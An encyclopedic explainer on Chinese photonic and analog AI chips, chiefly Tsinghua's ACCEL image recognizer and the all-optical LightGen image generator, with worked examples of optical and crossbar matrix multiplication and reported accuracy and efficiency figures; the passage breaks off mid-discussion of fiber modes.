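# Chinese photonic and analog AI chips and their reported efficiency gains

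## The three chips reported and the ideas behind them

Photonic and analog AI chips carry out the arithmetic of neural networks with continuous physical quantities, such as the brightness of light or the voltage on a wire, instead of digital bits. This approach is called analog computing. Photonic (or optical) computing is the branch of it in which light does the arithmetic as it passes through a device. These chips are attractive because neural networks mostly need one kind of sum, which both light and electric current perform naturally, quickly and with little energy.

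In January 2026, news outlets reported that three Chinese photonic and analog chips had outperformed graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia by large factors on certain tasks. Most large AI models run on GPUs. ACCEL recognizes images using light and analog electronics. LightGen generates images using only light. A chip from Peking University splits large tables of numbers into smaller ones, a calculation useful for recommending films or compressing pictures. All three are research prototypes. The two optical chips perform inference, which means running a trained model rather than training one.

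### What was new in January 2026, and who built it

ACCEL was more than two years old when TechRadar's *Not exactly a DeepSeek moment for AI accelerators* introduced it and LightGen as new chips. Chen, Nazhamaiti and colleagues (2023) described ACCEL in *All-analog photoelectronic chip for high-speed vision tasks*, published in *Nature* on 25 October 2023. The press covered it at the time, including in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Chinese scientists develop super-efficient all-analog photoelectronic chip* (2023), dated 6 November. All twelve authors worked at Tsinghua University in Beijing, in departments ranging from automation to precision instruments.

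Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) presented LightGen in *All optical synthesis chip for large scale intelligent semantic vision generation*, published in *Science* in December 2025. The journal's publisher, AAAS, dated its press release, *Introducing LightGen, a chip for ultra-fast, ultra-efficient generative AI* (2025), 18 December. *All-optical chips for large-scale intelligent vision generation* (2026), a summary by the optical-chip company Lightelligence, gives 19 December. The time difference between Washington and Shanghai probably explains the extra day. China Daily (2026) carried the story again on 1 January.

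LightGen was built by a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Tsinghua University under Yitong Chen of Shanghai Jiao Tong, according to Zhang's *Chinese team builds optical chip AI that is 100 times faster*. Chen is an assistant professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong's School of Integrated Circuits, according to the university's *New optical chip can help advance generative AI* (2025). Chen is also the first author of the ACCEL paper and the only person named on both the ACCEL and LightGen papers. Because the two optical chips share a lead researcher and much of their method, LightGen is better read as a successor to ACCEL than as an independent confirmation of it.

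The third chip comes from a group at Peking University, which published its work in *Nature Communications*. Сизов's *China has developed an energy-efficient chip for AI* relies on the news agency Kazinform, which relied on the *South China Morning Post*. That account mentions personalized recommendations and image processing as uses for the chip.

Two other Chinese projects are easy to confuse with these three. Zhong Sun and colleagues at Peking University published a different analog chip, designed for precision, in *Nature Electronics* on 13 October 2025. It became famous for a comparison with Nvidia's H100 GPU, but that comparison was a projection that Peking University tied to "future improvements". Swarajya (2026) ran a story on this October chip on 23 January, in the same weeks as the coverage of the newer one. On 1 January, a separate Tsinghua group published SUANPAN, a photonic machine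 that classified handwritten digits with 88% accuracy, as Tsinghua University (2026) reports.

### Why neural networks come down to matrix multiplication

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. In an image recognizer, the first list holds the brightness of every pixel and the last holds a score for every possible label. Each layer computes each of its outputs as a weighted sum of its inputs, and training adjusts the weights. A layer's weights form a table, or matrix, so computing all the weighted sums means multiplying that matrix by the list of inputs.

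Take a layer with two inputs, 3 and 4, and two outputs. Let the weights for the first output be 2 and 1, and those for the second 1 and 3. Then:

- first output = 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10
- second output = 1 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 15

This takes four multiplications and two additions. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs takes a million multiplications and nearly as many additions. The layer then applies a simple nonlinear function, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero, only 1,000 times, once per output. Doubling the layer's width quadruples the matrix work but only doubles the nonlinear work. Multiplying a vector (a list of numbers) by a matrix is therefore the operation that neural networks perform most often, in both training and inference, according to *Applications and Techniques for Fast Machine Learning in Science*.

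The nonlinear step takes little computation on a digital chip, but a network needs it. If two layers only multiplied by matrices *A* and then *B*, a single layer with the matrix *BA* would give the same result, so the extra layer would add nothing. This step is hard to do optically because light travelling through ordinary glass behaves linearly. In the ACCEL paper, Chen and colleagues list the difficulty of building optical nonlinearity among the main practical weaknesses of earlier photonic systems.

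Digital chips multiply quickly, but they must first fetch the weights from memory. If each weight of the 1,000 × 1,000 layer occupies one byte, the chip moves a million bytes to perform about two million operations, or one multiplication and one addition per byte. *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems* attributes most of the limit on processing time and energy to this traffic between memory and processor. *Applications and Techniques for Fast Machine Learning in Science* makes a similar point, that communication could dominate the energy use of advanced digital hardware. Its share depends on the model, the memory and the number of inputs that the chip handles together.

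That last factor is why GPUs usually process inputs in batches, running a group through the network at the same time. With a batch of 100 images, the chip uses each weight it fetches for all 100, so each byte supports 200 operations instead of two. Batching doesn't help a system that must process a single image immediately, such as a camera on a fast machine.

Analog chips attack the traffic itself. The weights stay where they are, as physical properties of the device, and the signals pass through them.

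### The same sum with currents

The electrical version uses two laws from school physics. By Ohm's law, the current through a component equals its conductance (how easily it lets current pass) times the voltage across it, or *I* = *G* × *V*, so the component multiplies the two values. By Kirchhoff's current law, the total current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out, so joining wires adds their currents.

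A crossbar array is a grid of wires with a memory cell at each crossing. In resistive memory (RRAM), each cell stores one weight as an adjustable conductance. The inputs arrive as voltages on the rows. Each cell passes a current equal to its weight times its input, and each column adds up the currents from its cells.

If 0.1 volt represents an input of 1, and 10 microsiemens (the siemens is the unit of conductance) represents a weight of 1, the two rows in the small example above carry 0.3 and 0.4 volts. The cells in the first column have conductances of 20 and 10 microsiemens, so they pass 6 and 4 microamperes, and the column delivers 10. The cells in the second column have conductances of 10 and 30 microsiemens, so they pass 3 and 12 microamperes, and the column delivers 15. Both answers appear together, as soon as the currents settle. A larger grid would still need only one step, because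 all its cells conduct at the same time.

This method is less exact than digital arithmetic. If the first cell drifts from 20 to 21 microsiemens, the first answer becomes 10.3, while a digital chip would return 10 every time. Conductance also cannot be negative, but neural network weights often are. One remedy is to give each output two wires, one for positive and one for negative contributions, and subtract the second from the first. ACCEL's electronic half does this with currents from light detectors instead of memory cells.

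A crossbar can also run the sum backwards. With amplifiers that feed the outputs back into the grid, the user supplies the currents and the circuit settles at the voltages that would have produced them. In the example, inputs of 10 and 15 would give 3 and 4, apart from a change of sign. This solves a pair of simultaneous equations. A digital processor solves such equations in a series of steps, and the number of steps grows roughly with the cube of the number of unknowns. The review *Toward memristive in-memory computing* describes a circuit by Sun and colleagues that solves them in one step, demonstrated on a grid of 3 × 3 cells. Work of this kind is the background to the Peking University chip.

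### The same sum with light

There are two ways to add with light, and the simpler one uses brightness. A photodiode, a detector that turns light into current, responds to the total power that falls on it. Suppose two separate lamps emit 3 and 4 milliwatts, and filters pass 20% of the first lamp's light and 10% of the second's to one photodiode. The filters multiply each lamp's power by a fraction, and the photodiode adds the results: 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 milliwatt. If a second photodiode gets 10% of the first lamp's light and 30% of the second's, it receives 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5 milliwatts. These totals are the 10 and 15 from the earlier example, divided by 10.

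Brightness is never negative, however, and filters can only dim. Lasers allow more, because the light in a laser beam is an orderly wave, and waves can cancel. When two waves from the same laser meet, their heights add first, and the detector then registers the square of the total. For waves with heights *a* and *b*, one of them delayed by an angle φ (a full cycle is 360°), the detected brightness is

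*a*² + *b*² + 2*ab* cos φ.

Two waves with heights of 3 and 4 give a brightness of 49 when they are in step, because the detector squares their combined height. If they are half a cycle apart, crests meet troughs and the brightness drops to 1. A quarter of a cycle gives 25. Delaying a wave by half a cycle therefore has the same effect as multiplying it by −1, and delays between zero and half a cycle provide a range of weights. The squaring also provides a nonlinear step, which light in glass lacks.

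Both optical chips rely on diffraction, the spreading of light after it passes a small opening or a fine pattern. A diffractive layer is a plate with a pattern that delays the light by a different amount at each point. From every point the light fans out towards the next plane, and there the waves from all the points add up. If *x*ⱼ is the wave that arrives at point *j* of the plate, the wave at point *k* of the next plane is

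*y*ₖ = Σⱼ *h*ₖⱼ · exp(*i*φⱼ) · *x*ⱼ.

Here φⱼ is the delay that the plate imposes at point *j*, and *h*ₖⱼ describes how the wave changes on the way from *j* to *k*. The delay φⱼ is an angle. The waves *x*ⱼ and *y*ₖ and the factors *h*ₖⱼ and exp(*i*φⱼ) are complex numbers, which record height and delay together. Each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so the expression is a matrix multiplication, and Chen and colleagues treat it as one in the ACCEL paper. A finished plate draws no power. Light takes about half a nanosecond to travel the roughly 15 centimetres between ACCEL's plate and its detectors.

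In the formula, the wavelength and the distances fix every *h*ₖⱼ, so the designer can choose only the delays. A plate of 400 × 400 points, the size that Chen and colleagues used in ACCEL's hardest image test, has 160,000 delays. The matrix that carries light from it to another plane of the same size has 25.6 billion entries. Training could set each entry separately in a digital layer of that size, but in the optical layer the 160,000 delays determine them all, so the size of the matrix is a poor measure of how much the layer can learn.

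The same caution applies to the term "photonic neuron", which means one pixel of a diffractive layer and sets one delay. AAAS's count of more than two million photonic neurons on LightGen is therefore closer to a count of adjustable weights than to a count of neurons in a digital network, where a single neuron may have thousands of weights.

### Getting numbers in and out

Analog arithmetic starts and ends with physical quantities, but most data are digital, so they have to be converted. A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) turns a stored number into a voltage or a setting that controls light. An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) turns a voltage or current into a number. For input, optical experiments often use a spatial light modulator (SLM), a small display that imprints a digital image onto a beam of light.

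Converters take time and energy, and more precise ones take more of both. A large analog array can still save time and energy overall because it performs many multiplications per conversion. A crossbar with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns needs 1,000 conversions going in and 1,000 coming out, but performs a million multiplications in between. In a small array, the converters can easily use up the savings from analog computing. Chen and colleagues name analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) as a cause of both slow frame rates and high energy use in machine vision, so they designed ACCEL to pass its photocurrents straight to analog electronics. Other designers keep the converters and try to make them more efficient. IBM Research, for example, describes a 64-tile analog chip that combines compact ADCs with blocks of digital circuitry.

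### Units of speed and energy

In this field, an operation is usually one multiplication or one addition. TOPS stands for trillions of operations per second, and 1,000 TOPS make one peta-operation per second, the unit used in the ACCEL paper. These units don't account for precision, so an operation on 32-bit numbers counts the same as one on 8-bit numbers, or as one in which the weight can only be +1 or −1, as in ACCEL's electronic half. Using them also requires counting the operations, which is straightforward for a program but much harder for a beam of light.

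Latency is the time from the arrival of an input to its answer, and throughput is the amount of work a system completes per second. A device can truthfully be advertised as faster than another if it is better on either measure, even if it is much worse on the other. For example, a GPU that processes a batch of 100 images in one millisecond has a latency of one millisecond and a throughput of 100,000 images per second. A second device that processes images one at a time, taking 0.02 milliseconds for each, answers 50 times sooner but completes only 50,000 images per second.

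TOPS/W, or trillions of operations per second per watt, measures energy efficiency. A watt is one joule per second, so the seconds cancel:

1 TOPS/W = 10¹² operations per second ÷ 1 joule per second = 10¹² operations per joule.

At 1 TOPS/W, one operation uses 10⁻¹² joule, or one picojoule. The energy per operation in picojoules is 1 divided by the TOPS/W. Chen and colleagues give about 0.52 TOPS/W for GPUs, or 1.9 picojoules per operation, and 1.58 TOPS/W for earlier optical networks, or 0.63 picojoules. At 1,000 TOPS/W, an operation would use a thousandth of a picojoule.

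TOPS/W is a ratio, so it does not measure speed. A device that performs a billion operations per second on one milliwatt has the same TOPS/W as one that performs a trillion on one watt. The ratio also depends on the system boundary, which is the list of parts whose time and energy are counted. A figure for the light-processing plate alone, without the laser, the modulator and the converters, would be far higher than a figure for the whole apparatus.

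The table gives the physical state of each chip alongside its task, since "chip" covers rather different objects in the three cases.

| Chip | Task | Medium | Publication | What physically existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCEL (Tsinghua University) | Recognizing images and short video sequences | Light, then analog electric currents | *Nature*, October 2023 | An electronic chip of about 2.3 × 2.0 mm with 1,024 photodiodes, and separate etched glass plates or an SLM, in a laboratory set-up with a laser |
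| LightGen (Shanghai Jiao Tong University, with Tsinghua University) | Generating and altering images, video and 3D scenes | Light | *Science*, December 2025 | An optical chip with more than two million photonic neurons, with input devices to feed it |
| Unnamed chip (Peking University) | Factorizing tables of numbers, for recommendations and image compression | Electric currents in resistive memory | *Nature Communications* | A research prototype with resistive memory cells |

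## ACCEL: recognizing images with light and photocurrents

ACCEL, short for All-analog Chip Combining Electronics and Light, sorts images into a small number of categories. In the hardest image test that Chen and colleagues gave it, ACCEL had to identify whether each picture showed a sorrel (a reddish-brown horse), an ambulance or a wardrobe. Light from the picture passes through one or two patterned glass plates, which redistribute it, and lands on a 32 × 32 grid of photodiodes. A circuit adds and subtracts the photodiodes' currents to produce one voltage for each category, and the highest voltage determines the answer.

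### How a glass plate multiplies by a matrix

ACCEL sits where a camera has its sensor, in the plane where lenses form an image of the scene. Its diffractive layers, also called phase masks, are plates of silica glass 0.6 millimetres thick. Each carries a grid of tiny squares etched to eight different depths. Light travels more slowly through glass than through air, so deeper squares delay it less. The etching goes down to 1,050 nanometres in steps of about 150. Each step shifts the laboratory laser's green light by roughly an eighth of a cycle, so the eight depths cover the whole cycle.

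All the mixing of light happens in the empty space on either side of a plate. Kulce, Mengu and colleagues (2020), in *All-Optical Information Processing Capacity of Diffractive Surfaces*, therefore write the whole passage as a product of three matrices:

**y** = *H*₂ · *T* · *H*₁ · **x**

Here **x** is the light at the input, **y** is the light at the detectors, and *H*₁ and *H*₂ describe how light spreads on its way to the mask and away from it. The matrix *T* describes the mask. Its off-diagonal entries are zero because each square affects only the light that passes through it. Its diagonal entries represent the delays the designer chooses.

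A simplified version has two input points, a mask with two squares, and two detectors. In this version, light from each input reaches both squares equally strongly, and the diagonal paths are a quarter of a wavelength longer than the straight ones. The same is true between the squares and the detectors. Light enters only at the first input. It can reach the first detector straight through the first square or along two diagonals through the second square, and the light on the diagonal route arrives half a cycle later. If the mask adds no delay, these two waves cancel. Both routes to the second detector include one diagonal, so the waves arrive in step and all the light ends up there.

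If the second square delays the light by half a cycle, the waves arrive in step at the first detector and cancel at the second, so all the light moves to the first. In general, a delay of φ sends a share sin²(φ/2) of the light to the first detector, which is a quarter at 60°, half at 90° and all of it at 180°. Adding the single half-cycle delay changes all four entries of the mask's matrix, which goes from swapping the two inputs to passing each straight through and reversing the sign of the second.

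Kulce and colleagues proved that a single plate with *N* squares can control at most *N* independent quantities in the matrix, and that two plates with *N*₁ and *N*₂ squares can control *N*₁ + *N*₂ − 1. ACCEL's two plates of 400 × 400 squares can therefore control 319,999, while the matrix that links an image of 256 × 256 pixels to 1,024 photodiodes has about 67 million entries. In simulated image tests, Kulce and colleagues found that adding a second plate helped more than adding squares to the first.

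### From brightness to a category

ACCEL would be much less capable if its photodiodes did not square the amplitude of the light waves. Lin, Rivenson and colleagues introduced networks made of diffractive layers in *All-Optical Machine Learning Using Diffractive Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They 3D-printed five plates that recognized handwritten digits and called the stack a deep neural network. Wei, Huang and colleagues objected in *Comment on "All-optical machine learning using diffractive deep neural networks"* (2018) that a stack of passive plates, however many it has, can do no more than one layer of a digital network, because the plates' matrices combine into one.

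The same objection applies to ACCEL's two plates. The second plate only widens the choice of matrices. The circuit behind the photodiodes does add a layer, because the squaring comes in between. Chen and colleagues write the full calculation as

**V** = *b* · *f*(*w* · **x**),

where **x** is the image, *w* is the matrix of the optical part, *f* is the response of the photodiodes, *b* holds the weights in the circuit, and **V** is the list of output voltages. A digital network of this shape would have one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, which is small and shallow by current standards.

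Each photodiode shares its pixel with three switches and 16 bits of static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory found in ordinary processors. One switch resets the pixel. The other two can connect the photodiode to either of two long wires, a positive line and a negative line, and a stored bit decides which. Both lines start at the same voltage, and the photocurrents then drain charge from them. After a time *t*, the voltage drops on the two lines differ by

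Δ*V*ⱼ = (*t* / *C*) · Σᵢ *b*ⱼᵢ *I*ᵢ.

*I*ᵢ is the current from photodiode *i*, and *b*ⱼᵢ is +1 if that photodiode feeds the positive line for output *j* and −1 if it feeds the negative line. *C* is the capacitance of a line, the charge needed to change its voltage by one volt.

Suppose a picture of an ambulance produces currents of 9, 2, 6 and 3 nanoamperes in a chip with only four photodiodes. If the circuit waits 10 nanoseconds and each line has a capacitance of one picofarad, every nanoampere lowers its line by 10 microvolts. Three made-up sets of weights then give these results:

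| Category | Weights of the four photodiodes | Drop on the positive line | Drop on the negative line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorrel | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 110 µV | 90 µV | 20 µV |
| Ambulance | +1, −1, +1, −1 | 150 µV | 50 µV | 100 µV |
| Wardrobe | −1, +1, +1, −1 | 80 µV | 120 µV | −40 µV |

A comparator, a circuit that finds the larger of two voltages, picks out the ambulance. These voltages are tiny but realistic. Chen and colleagues put their chip's noise at 6.4 microvolts and count the signal as readable once it has built up to about ten times that.

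The real chip computes its categories one at a time because they all use the same photodiodes. Before each output, it resets the lines and connects the photodiodes according to the next set of bits. Each pixel has 16 bits, so the chip can produce at most 16 outputs. The number of photodiodes on a line varies between outputs, and more photodiodes give a line higher capacitance, so the same charge would lower its voltage less. Chen and colleagues added compensation circuits to keep the two lines comparable.

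### What the circuit saves by leaving out converters

A conventional optical system would digitize the signal from every photodiode and do the remaining computation on a digital processor. Chen and colleagues estimate that one analog-to-digital conversion takes several orders of magnitude more energy than one optical multiplication and addition. In the three-category test, ACCEL compares three analog voltages without digitizing any of the photodiode signals.

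A chapter by ACCEL's designers in *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025), by Brunner, Shastri and colleagues, reports that the chip reduces converter overhead by more than 98% with no loss of accuracy. The ACCEL paper bases its figure of 98% on a simulation with handwritten digits. The simulated mask condensed each image of 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 numbers, into a 4 × 4 grid of light patches, or 16 numbers. A three-layer digital network recognized the digits from these 16 numbers as well as it did from the full images. However, handwritten digits are unusually easy to compress, and Chen and colleagues expect harder tasks, or a simpler network behind the mask, to need more measurements.

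The researchers also tested ACCEL with a small digital layer. In this version, the chip produces all 16 outputs, a single 10-bit ADC converts them, and the digital layer uses 16 × 10 weights to turn them into scores for ten categories. This takes 16 conversions per image, still far fewer than 1,024. ACCEL's best results on the ten-category tests came from this version, which is no longer all-analog.

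### Training in simulation and correcting the real device

Chen and colleagues trained ACCEL as a computer model in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software; the hardware does not learn while it runs. The model calculates how light from a training image would pass through the masks, what current each photodiode would produce and what voltages would come out. It then compares the voltages with the correct label to find the error. Because every step follows a known formula, the software can use backpropagation, the standard method for training digital networks, to work backwards and calculate how the error would change if each delay or weight changed slightly.

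In the toy mask above, suppose the light should reach the first detector but the delay is 60°, so only a quarter of the light arrives there. The slope of sin²(φ/2) is positive at 60°, so the software increases the delay slightly and repeats the process. Over many rounds, the delay approaches 180°. ACCEL's training adjusts hundreds of thousands of delays this way, along with the circuit's weights. After training, the delays determine the pattern to etch, and the weights are stored as bits.

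A real device never quite matches its model, because the etching is slightly off or the plate sits a fraction of a millimetre to one side. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Large-scale neuromorphic optoelectronic computing with a reconfigurable diffractive processing unit*, showed how much such errors can reduce accuracy. Their machine, an earlier Tsinghua project on which ACCEL's lead author also worked, passed light through three programmable layers in turn. It recognized 97.6% of handwritten digits in simulation but only 63.9% when the team loaded the same settings into the hardware. In simulation, one image of a zero sent 90.8% of its light to the detector region for "0". In the experiment, only 5.5% arrived there and 25.2% went to the region for "6", so the machine misclassified the image as a six.

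Zhou and colleagues fixed this with what they call adaptive training. They measured the light leaving the first layer, retrained the later layers in simulation with these measurements as input, and then repeated this at the next layer. Adaptive training and a final adjustment of the output scores raised the accuracy on hardware to 96.0%. With only 2% of the training images, they reached 93.9%.

ACCEL uses the same idea, but its etched glass mask cannot be adjusted, so the circuit has to make all the corrections. Chen and colleagues use the photodiode array as a simple camera to record the light patterns that the real mask produces, then retrain the circuit's weights on these recordings. In simulation, retraining with at most a tenth of the training images was enough to compensate for three kinds of fault: random errors in the mask's delays, a sideways shift of the pattern by one column of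 photodiodes, and a rotation of 5°. The team's code repository, *ACCEL*, contains a program for each fault and lists an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics card as the hardware for running them, so the training still relies on a GPU.

Another way to deal with misalignment is to shift the simulated layers at random during training, so that the finished design tolerates small errors. *Misalignment Resilient Diffractive Optical Networks* (2020) calls this "vaccination". Vaccination needs no measurements on the finished device, whereas adaptive training fits the weights to the faults of one device, so another copy of the chip would need its own correction.

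### The laboratory set-up

The electronic half of ACCEL is a microchip made with a standard 180-nanometre process, an old manufacturing generation far coarser than the ones used for GPUs. Switches, wiring and memory take up most of each pixel, and the photodiodes cover only 9% of the array's area, so most of the light reaching the array misses them.

The rest of the apparatus is larger. In the main experiments, a green laser with a wavelength of 532 nanometres shone through a beam expander onto a spatial light modulator (SLM), which wrote the test images onto the beam. ACCEL thus received images from a dataset in these tests rather than light from real objects. The light then passed through one or two masks to the chip. A single mask was placed 150 millimetres from the chip. When there were two, they were 140 millimetres apart, and the second was 145 millimetres from the chip.

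Chen and colleagues describe the mask and the circuit as parts of a single chip, but the 15-centimetre gap between them is too large for a compact package. Smaller squares in the mask would allow a shorter gap, because they spread light at wider angles and so let it mix over a shorter distance. The team's most favourable simulations assumed squares of 3 micrometres and a gap of 3 millimetres. The squares in the experiments measured 9.2 micrometres, and this difference affected accuracy as well as size.

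### How accurately ACCEL recognized images

Chen and colleagues used three standard sets of small images, each with ten categories: handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and cursive Japanese characters (Kuzushiji-MNIST, or KMNIST). For these tests, the team replaced the glass mask with a second SLM so that they could load a different pattern of delays for each set. The three-category test used glass masks and 256 × 256 pixel pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All the results in the table come from hardware.

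| Test | Mask | All-analog | With the small digital layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 categories | SLM | 90.9% | 97.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 categories | SLM | 80.9% | 85.5% |
| KMNIST, 10 categories | SLM | 67.6% | 74.6% |
| ImageNet, 3 categories | One glass plate | 80.7% | Not reported |
| ImageNet, 3 categories | Two glass plates | 82.0% | Not reported |

The scores for the ten-category sets come from the first 1,000 test images of each. Chance could move a score by about two percentage points on MNIST and three on KMNIST, which is too little to explain the gap between the columns. The digital layer has only 160 weights, but they can take many values, while the circuit's weights can only be +1 or −1. The digital layer also combines 16 measurements, while the all-analog version has ten. The 85.5% for Fashion-MNIST in the ACCEL paper's abstract is for the version with the digital layer.

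In simulation, all-analog ACCEL reached 98% accuracy on MNIST, seven percentage points more than the hardware. Chen and colleagues attribute most of this difference to the squares of the SLM, which are coarser than the simulated ones. A simulation with the real dimensions came close to the measured accuracy. The 98% is therefore a projection for a device with finer masks, which they did not build.

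In simulations on MNIST, the optics alone scored 66% and the circuit alone 89%. The hardware, which combines the two, scored only about two points higher than the simulated circuit alone. Yet the optics account for more than 99% of the operations counted in ACCEL's speed figures.

Chen and colleagues compared ACCEL with two digital networks on the ImageNet pictures. ACCEL classified 82.0% correctly, compared with 75.3% for a three-layer fully connected network and 85.3% for LeNet-5. In a fully connected network, every neuron receives every output of the layer before. LeNet-5 is a convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns anywhere in the image. Convolution suits pictures much better, so the fully connected network is a weak baseline and LeNet-5 is the more informative comparison, though it dates from 1998.

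### Moving vehicles, short exposures and a phone flashlight

ACCEL can also handle short sequences if a digital memory stores its outputs. The team generated 10,000 artificial traffic clips, each with three frames, in which a vehicle moves up, down, left, right or along the line of sight. For each frame, the chip produces 16 outputs, and comparators reduce each to a single bit. After three frames, a small digital layer uses the 48 stored bits to choose one of the five directions. ACCEL classified 92.6% of 500 test clips correctly. The circuit without a mask scored 1.8 percentage points lower, a difference of nine clips, and the optics without the circuit scored 11.6 points lower.

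These results come from well-lit tests, in which each frame received 5 femtojoules (5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules) of light per square micrometre. The mask was more useful when Chen and colleagues cut the light to 0.14 femtojoules, or about 375 photons, per square micrometre. At that level, noise spoiled the image that the photodiodes recorded without a mask, but the features were still detectable with the mask in place. In such low light, ACCEL scored up to 29.4% higher than the optics or the circuit alone.

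The mask helps because it concentrates the light on fewer photodiodes. A count of *N* photons fluctuates by about √*N*, and each photodiode and its wiring add further noise. If 400 photons reach a single photodiode that adds an uncertainty of 20, the total uncertainty is √(400 + 20²), or about 28. If the same light spreads over four such photodiodes, the uncertainty of their sum rises to √(400 + 4 × 20²), or about 45. Chen and colleagues also simulated noise during training, so the trained masks favour concentrated patterns.

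"Low light" here can mean a very short exposure, even in a bright scene. ACCEL takes about 240 nanoseconds to classify an image into one of ten categories. To deliver 0.14 femtojoules per square micrometre in that time, the light has to be more than half as strong as direct sunlight. ACCEL's robustness to noise is therefore more a requirement for its speed than evidence that it could recognize images at night.

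Most of the experiments used a laser. Diffractive networks usually fail with everyday light, whose waves have no fixed relation to one another. To test ACCEL with such light, Chen and colleagues lit a moving vehicle pattern with a phone flashlight and narrowed the imaging system's aperture, which makes the remaining light more orderly but also dimmer. After training on 400 sequences for this task, ACCEL identified the direction of motion correctly in 85 of 100 tests. With so few tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from the high seventies to the low nineties. Still, this experiment is the closest to the team's intended uses, such as driving and factory inspection, where light from the scene would enter the device directly, without an SLM.

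### Distance from current computer vision

ACCEL was tested on three ImageNet categories, where random guessing would score 33%. The full ImageNet test has 1,000 categories, so guessing would score 0.1%, and digital networks passed 90% accuracy on it in the early 2020s. On handwritten digits, even the version of ACCEL with a digital layer made more errors than LeNet-4, a 1990s network with an error rate of 1.1%. ACCEL also assigns a single label to the whole image, while current vision systems can find and outline many objects in one picture.

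Some of this gap is due to ACCEL's small size. More memory in each pixel would allow more than 16 outputs, and simulations with six masks raised the three-category score to 84.0%. Adding nonlinear layers is harder, because each one would require converting the circuit's outputs back into light, for example with a light source and an array of tiny mirrors. Chen and colleagues propose chaining several ACCELs in this way. They acknowledge in their *Roadmap* chapter that analog errors would build up along the chain, and they rely on adaptive training to contain them.

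### What can be reprogrammed

The circuit's weights take up 1,024 × 16 bits, or two kilobytes, and can be rewritten at any time. The etched plates are permanent. Replacing them with an SLM makes the optics programmable too, but uses some power.

Chen and colleagues kept one mask in place, changed only the weights for each of their three sets of small images, and got results comparable to those with a new mask for each set. A mask trained on all three sets together lost only a little accuracy. But the sets are very similar, each consisting of small, centred shapes in ten categories. It is less clear whether one mask could serve tasks as different as reading characters and judging traffic. Zhang, Fröch and colleagues (2025), in *Applicability of Metalenses for Generalizable Computer Vision*, regard poor generalization as a serious obstacle to the wide use of fixed optical front ends, even though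 such devices can cut energy use by orders of magnitude. One response, taken in *Optical metasurfaces for general vision processing on the edge*, is to design fixed optics around operations that many vision tasks share. ACCEL's masks, in contrast, are trained for particular sets of images, so a task that needs different features would need a new mask.

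## LightGen: generating images with light alone

LightGen turns one image into another, whereas ACCEL reduces an image to a few voltages. LightGen compresses the incoming image into about 100 spots of light and builds a new image of up to 512 × 512 pixels from them. Depending on the layers the light passes through, the result may be an animal's face, a clean copy of a noisy original, a picture in the style of Van Gogh or a chair seen from a new angle. The system uses electronics to write the input and record the output, and light to do the computation in between.

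### How an encoder and a generator make pictures

LightGen follows the design of the variational autoencoder, a digital model from 2013 with two networks trained together. The first network, the encoder, compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent space. The second, the generator (or decoder), rebuilds the image from that list. The list is too short to record every pixel, so the encoder learns to record the features that differ most from image to image, such as the colour of a dog's coat or the direction it faces.

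A model that has only learned to copy images is bad at generating new ones, because most random lists of numbers match nothing it has learned. The variational autoencoder addresses this by adding noise during training. For each number in the list, the encoder supplies a range, and the generator receives a random value from it. Suppose one number stands for the coat, from −2 for black to +2 for white, and a grey dog gets the range 0.1 ± 0.5. The generator may receive 0.4 in one round and −0.3 in the next, and it has to turn both into a believable dog. Training also pulls all the ranges towards one bell curve centred on zero. A user can then draw a new list from that curve and pass it through the generator to get an image that was not in the training set.

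### From the display to the camera

In LightGen, a green laser with the same wavelength as ACCEL's (532 nanometres) lights an SLM, which writes the input image onto the beam. The beam then enters the encoder, whose diffractive layers occupy less than 35 square millimetres, according to Lightelligence. The encoder redistributes the light into a 10 × 10 array of optical fibers, and the light leaves the fibers as 100 round spots. The generator, another set of diffractive layers, spreads and mixes the spots into a picture, which a scientific camera records.

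Like ACCEL's masks, the layers are silica glass etched to eight depths, but their squares are 3 micrometres wide, a size that ACCEL's designers had only simulated. Alternating squares of width *p* deflect light of wavelength λ by an angle whose sine is λ/(2*p*), about 1.7° for ACCEL's squares and 5.1° for LightGen's. The wider angle allows the layers to be placed close together in a single package.

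Zhang gives the chip's area as 136.5 square millimetres. Two million squares, each about 3 micrometres wide, would fill a square just over 4 millimetres wide. The laser, the SLM and the camera are separate devices.

Lightelligence describes the pictures as colour images, but light of a single wavelength cannot carry a colour photograph. Presumably, the red, green and blue versions pass through the optics separately and a computer combines the recordings.

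The arrangement has a forerunner, also with Yitong Chen as a first author. *Photonic unsupervised learning variational autoencoder for high-throughput and low-latency image transmission* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) described an optical variational autoencoder for sending images through fibers. Unlike LightGen, which makes something new from its input, this system was meant to reproduce it. Tsinghua University's *All-Optical Encoder-Decoder for High-Performance Image Communication* (2024) explains that each lens in an array focused one region of the encoded light into its own fiber. A second optical network rebuilt the image at the far end. The system preserved the shapes of adrenal glands in medical scans while compressing the images by a factor of 87. At the same ratio, the discrete cosine transform, the method behind JPEG files, lost all the detail.

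### Why a single-mode fiber compresses an image

A digital network shortens a list of numbers by using a matrix with fewer rows than columns. Doing the same with light is harder, because a glass plate rearranges a beam but removes almost none of its independent patterns, leaving the information spread over the whole beam. Lightelligence lists this as one of three obstacles to generative optics. The other two are the small size of earlier chips and training methods that need a known right answer for every input.

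LightGen's fibers do remove patterns. A fiber can carry only certain patterns of light, called modes, that keep their shape as they travel, and a narrower fiber carries fewer. Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching physical limits of latent dimensionality in optical computing*, a paper from another group at Shanghai Jiao Tong, estimate the number of modes in a flat light channel of width *W* as

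*Q* ≈ (2*W*/λ) · √(*n*²ₕᵢ − *n*²ₗₒ).

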